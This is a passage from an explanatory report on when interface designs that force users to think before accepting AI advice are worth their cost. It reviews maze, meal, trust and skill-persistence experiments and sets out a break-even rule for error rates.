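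A convincing test would need far more people than researchers have recruited so far. Suppose the reduction in overreliance really differs by 7 points between the groups, as it did in the meal experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need a standard error of about 2.5 points instead of 11. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 19 times as many participants, or nearly 4,000 people. Researchers could recruit fewer by using the full questionnaire and the full range of scores, or by giving each person more than three wrong suggestions per interface.

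## When forcing is worth its cost

A forcing step takes time and attention at every decision it interrupts, even when the AI is right. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on why people accept wrong advice. If they do so out of habit, a designer has to break the habit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead choose, perhaps without noticing, whether an answer is worth checking. If so, a designer can reduce overreliance without delaying anyone, by making the check easier or the right answer more valuable.

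### Weighing the effort of a check

The model comes from behavioural economics. A person who gets a suggestion from an AI can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the suggestion. Engaging can bring benefits, such as a bonus or professional pride, but it takes effort and time. People pick whichever strategy seems to offer the better trade-off.

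Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but a simple version fits in one line. Suppose a person who relies on the AI is right with probability *p* and a person who checks is right with probability *q*. If a right answer is worth *B* and checking takes effort worth *c*, then checking pays when

(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c*.

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checking catches every error, a check is worth, on average, a fifth of what a right answer earns. If a right answer earns 1 cent, hardly anyone would spend a minute on the check. If it earns 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents and more people would do it.

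In this model, explanations reduce overreliance mainly by lowering *c*. They can't lower it much if the task is easy, because checking already takes little work, or if following the explanation takes as long as solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations did little in earlier experiments because most of those experiments met one of these conditions.

### Five experiments with mazes

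Five studies with 731 people recruited online tested the model. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time in most of the studies. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

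| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; route highlighted or not | Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with highlighting, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the explanation made the mistake | No overreliance when the route changed colour at the wall |
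| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay people would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more for harder mazes and for highlighted routes |

The mazes in the first study were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Without explanations, people overrelied more on the medium mazes than on the small ones, as expected if people check less when checking is harder. Highlighting made no detectable difference in the small mazes, where people could find the exit quickly. In the largest mazes it reduced overreliance. It also raised overall accuracy there, which the forcing designs in the meal experiment did not.

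Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than a suggestion alone. They contained the same information as the highlighted route, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

The colour change in the third study worked perfectly, though only 15 people saw it. It is the least useful result for designers, because software that can detect where a route crosses a wall can reject the route.

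The fifth study measured how much people would pay for explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer was adjusted after each choice to approach the amount at which the person had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones (95 per cent interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions (10 to 28). In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents.

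These results fit the model well, but the five studies are not fully independent. The second and third reused participants from the first, and the people who got written directions joined later, so participants were not randomly assigned to explanations. The test of the bonus is stronger because each person worked for both amounts, in random order. It shows that people overrely less when they have more to gain, but not that their overreliance was calculated, since a larger reward could also interrupt a habit.

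### Making the check cheaper first

In this model, forcing designs make relying on the AI take more time or effort. A 30-second wait removes the time people save by accepting quickly. A judgment-first design makes them do the work anyway, so accepting the suggestion saves them little effort. Users spend this extra time and effort whether the AI is right or wrong, whereas an easy check takes little time in either case. A designer who accepts the model should therefore try to make checking easier before making acceptance harder. The dinner app, for example, could label each ingredient on the photograph, so that the word "cauliflower" appeared across the rice.

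Defenders of forcing can point out that few people in the meal experiment caught the AI's mistakes, even though they needed only a few seconds to compare its list of ingredients with the photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues class this as a task where checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the work, but they describe it as estimating calories, which participants did not have to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues could better reply that most participants earned a fixed fee, so even a few seconds of checking may have seemed a waste.

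Another reply is that few explanations are as easy to check as a route through a maze, where the user only has to see whether the route crosses a wall. An explanation of a diagnosis may only list the symptoms that influenced the AI most, and a doctor can agree with the list without learning whether the diagnosis is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and that many real ones say little about whether an answer is correct. When users can't easily check an answer, a forcing step may be the best remaining option, if they know enough to use it.

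People may also misjudge *p*. In the film-question experiments, participants were confident in answers from a model that was nearly always wrong. Someone who believes an AI is almost never wrong has no reason to check it, even when checking is easy. If she answers first, she at least finds out how often its answer differs from hers.

None of the five maze studies included a forcing step. The advice to make checking easier before adding one follows from the model, and no direct comparison of the two approaches supports it yet.

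### A break-even rule

A designer who has made checking as easy as possible still has to decide whether to add a forcing step. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong. Suppose that forcing raises the share of right decisions by *g* when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the AI is right. Let *k* be the cost of the user's time and annoyance per decision, in the same units. Forcing is worthwhile if

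*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *l* + *k*.

This is the sum from the start of the report with a price for the user's time, and it counts right answers instead of acceptances and rejections. If time costs nothing, the error rate at which forcing breaks even is

*e* = *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The 2021 results give a rough example. Buçinca and colleagues published the gains, while the losses come from the earlier reconstruction of the trials where the AI was right.

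| | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 19 points | 5 points | 21% |
| Both choices right | 6 points | 4.7 points | 44% |

The AI in that experiment was wrong 25 per cent of the time, slightly above the first break-even rate and well below the second. The average score with forcing therefore rose slightly on the first measure and fell slightly on the second.

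These rates are illustrative and too imprecise for a designer to use. Rounding alone could put the first break-even rate between about 16 and 25 per cent and the second between about 34 and 53 per cent. Chance variation in the results matters even more. If forcing did no harm when the AI was right, it would be worthwhile at any error rate, provided the extra time didn't matter. If the true loss was 10 points instead of 5, the break-even rate for ingredient detection would be 34 per cent.

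### Rare errors and costly errors

Many AI tools are wrong far less than a quarter of the time. Suppose one is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and forcing has the same effects on ingredient detection as before. Among 1,000 suggestions, forcing leads the user to make about 10 more correct decisions on the 50 wrong suggestions, but about 48 fewer on the 950 correct ones. Overall, she makes about 38 more mistakes, before counting her time.

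The effects might change over time, however. People who rarely see an error could trust the AI more and benefit more from an interruption, or they could stop taking the interruption seriously.

The sum also changes when some mistakes are much worse than others. Imagine an app that tells a woman with a nut allergy which dishes are safe. If she eats a dish that the app wrongly cleared, she could die. If she refuses one that it correctly cleared, she misses a dessert. Let a mistake after wrong advice be *w* times as costly as a mistake after good advice. The rule becomes

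*e* × *g* × *w* > (1 − *e*) × *l* + *k*.

Suppose an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and forcing raises users' accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong but lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. Ignoring the extra time users spend, forcing breaks even when *w*, the number of times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, is 5. If the AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, *w* has to be about 26. An allergic reaction is easily that much worse than a missed dessert, so forcing could be right for an app that checks food for allergens and wrong for one that only suggests recipes.

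Time can be added in the same way. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 suggestions takes more than eight hours. At a 5 per cent error rate, that is about 53 minutes for each additional wrong suggestion that the user handles correctly. If *w* is 20, each wait prevents harm equal to about a seventh of an ordinary mistake, after subtracting the good advice that people lose. The wait is then worthwhile if avoiding an ordinary mistake is worth more than about three and a half minutes of the user's time. (The gain and loss are averages for three forcing designs, only one of which had a fixed wait, so this too is only an example.)

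### Forcing only some decisions

Under the rule, forcing is most worthwhile where the AI's errors are most common. Suppose the AI with the 5 per cent error rate marks 100 of its 1,000 suggestions as doubtful, and 30 of those are wrong. If the forcing step appears only on these 100, it adds about six right decisions and loses three or four. Forcing on all 1,000 would instead produce a net loss of 38 right decisions, and the waiting time would be more than eight hours rather than 50 minutes. The gain depends on how many of the marked suggestions are wrong. If only 15 of the 100 were, forcing would again do slightly more harm than good.

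In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues proposed limiting the burden on users by forcing them to think only in the small share of cases where the system predicted that this would substantially improve the final decision. The prediction could draw on the AI's uncertainty about the case and the user's motivation to think.

The main weakness of using uncertainty to trigger the step is that it misses confident errors. In the example above, 20 of the 50 wrong suggestions never trigger it. If the dinner app misidentifies rice as cauliflower with high confidence, it won't interrupt the user, and a user who is used to interruptions may take the lack of one as a sign that the advice is safe. Users also have the least warning of confident errors, so they are left to catch them on their own.

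A forcing step triggered by high stakes would appear on confident errors as well as doubtful ones. A hospital knows which drugs are dangerous before any AI recommends a dose, and a bank knows which loans are large. However, people may already be checking these decisions carefully. The maze study with bonuses suggests that they check more when more depends on the answer, so forcing might add less where it seems most justified.

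The trigger could also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis and was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they rejected its answer 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent if it was higher.

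Srinivasan and Thomason therefore adjusted the help to the trust rating. Pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance. Pauses when trust was low did not reduce underreliance, possibly because people who distrust the AI use the time to confirm their own view. Giving reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, and for it when trust was low, reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

This approach avoids slowing down people who are already sceptical. But it requires measuring trust, which participants had to report after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, and none was accurate enough. In most workplaces, people also can't be told the right answer after each decision, so they would base their trust on much weaker evidence.

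Forcing may help some people more than others. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. People who overrelied more than most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. When this group worked under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The other participants were about as accurate either way on those puzzles, and faster when they saw the advice at once. The comparison was exploratory, and a real system would need some cases with known answers to identify who overrelies.

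Forcing some decisions may also change how people make the others. Without time pressure, people in the same experiment who got a random mix of designs followed wrong immediate advice more often than people who always got immediate advice. Exploratory results in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that people's strategies depend on the kind of help they saw earlier. A designer who forces 100 decisions out of 1,000 therefore can't assume, as in the calculation above, that people will treat the other 900 as before.

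### Learning from data when to help

A designer can have software learn a trigger instead of picking one by hand. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried a method in which a program learns from past records which action brought the best results in each situation. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For example, a set with pilates was better than one with running for someone who wanted to become more flexible.

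The software could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers collected data by having 142 people answer questions, with the kind of help chosen largely at random. The program then sorted the answers into 64 situations based on five factors: the person's need for cognition, their initial knowledge, their record on the topic so far, the topic itself, and whether the AI was right. When the goal was accuracy, the program did not count later effects and learned which kind of help had led to the most right answers in each situation. The data were thin, averaging about 13 answers for each combination of situation and help.

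The resulting policy was tested on new participants in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people who got help according to the policy were significantly more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI alone, which people working with an AI seldom are. For example, people low in need for cognition were right 77 per cent of the time in the larger experiment, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

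But the policy used information that no real system has, because the researchers substituted the AI's actual correctness for its uncertainty. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually withheld its advice or put it behind a button. In the original records, people low in need for cognition had clicked that button only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people high in it. So the policy protected people from wrong advice largely by not showing it to them, rather than by making them think about it.

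The experiments therefore show roughly what selective help could achieve with a perfect error detector. A real confidence score would do less well, and would do worst on wrong answers with high confidence scores. The experiments do not show that adapting help to people's need for cognition improved accuracy, because the accuracy policies for people high and low in the trait did not differ significantly.

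The larger experiment also tested explanations without recommendations when the AI was sometimes wrong, which Gajos and Mamykina's learning experiments had not done. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they also overrelied more (p = 0.04 for each). The misleading explanations were true but irrelevant. For example, a person who wanted flexibility might be told that running was suitably intense. With only two options, such a remark makes the AI's choice fairly clear, and people who work out the recommendation themselves may find it more convincing. Thinking harder about an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will notice when it supports the wrong answer.

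### Effects on later skill and persistence

The break-even rule treats each decision as if it had no effect on the next, but people get less practice when they copy an answer than when they solve the problem themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the help stops, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people.

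Participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each fraction problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The other group had no AI. After at most 10 to 15 minutes, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

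| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved repeat (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer questions in all three experiments. They also skipped significantly more questions in two of them, but not in the largest, the repeat with fractions (p = 0.24).

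The repeat experiment is also more reliable for fractions. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers, and the rule excluded 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it. In the repeat, they tested everyone's ability beforehand without AI, and the difference between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 to 6 points.

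How people used the AI seems to matter. In the repeat study, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to work.

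This gives some reason to hope that a forcing step would preserve skill, because it makes people do part of the work, but none of the three experiments tested one. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice harmed high-school students' later unaided work, and a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. They still expect AI that teaches through questions to help only "at the margins" while instant answers remain so tempting. They tested people immediately after a short session, so the effects might fade within hours or build up over years of use.

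A designer could add the value of practice to the left side of the rule, but that value depends on how often people will need the skill. Suppose a worker makes one decision in 50 without AI, and forcing preserves 6 points of accuracy on those decisions. Averaged over all her decisions, the gain is about a tenth of a point. In the example with a 5 per cent error rate, the loss from forcing was nearly 4 points, so including practice would not make forcing worthwhile. Practice matters more for a medical student, because most of the decisions that depend on her skill are still ahead of her.

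Skill also affects *g*, the gain when the AI is wrong. Forcing helped in the meal experiment because people could recognise rice and knew that it was starchy. If people lost that knowledge through years of copying answers, they would catch fewer mistakes during the same 30-second wait, and a calculation based on today's users would overstate the value of forcing.
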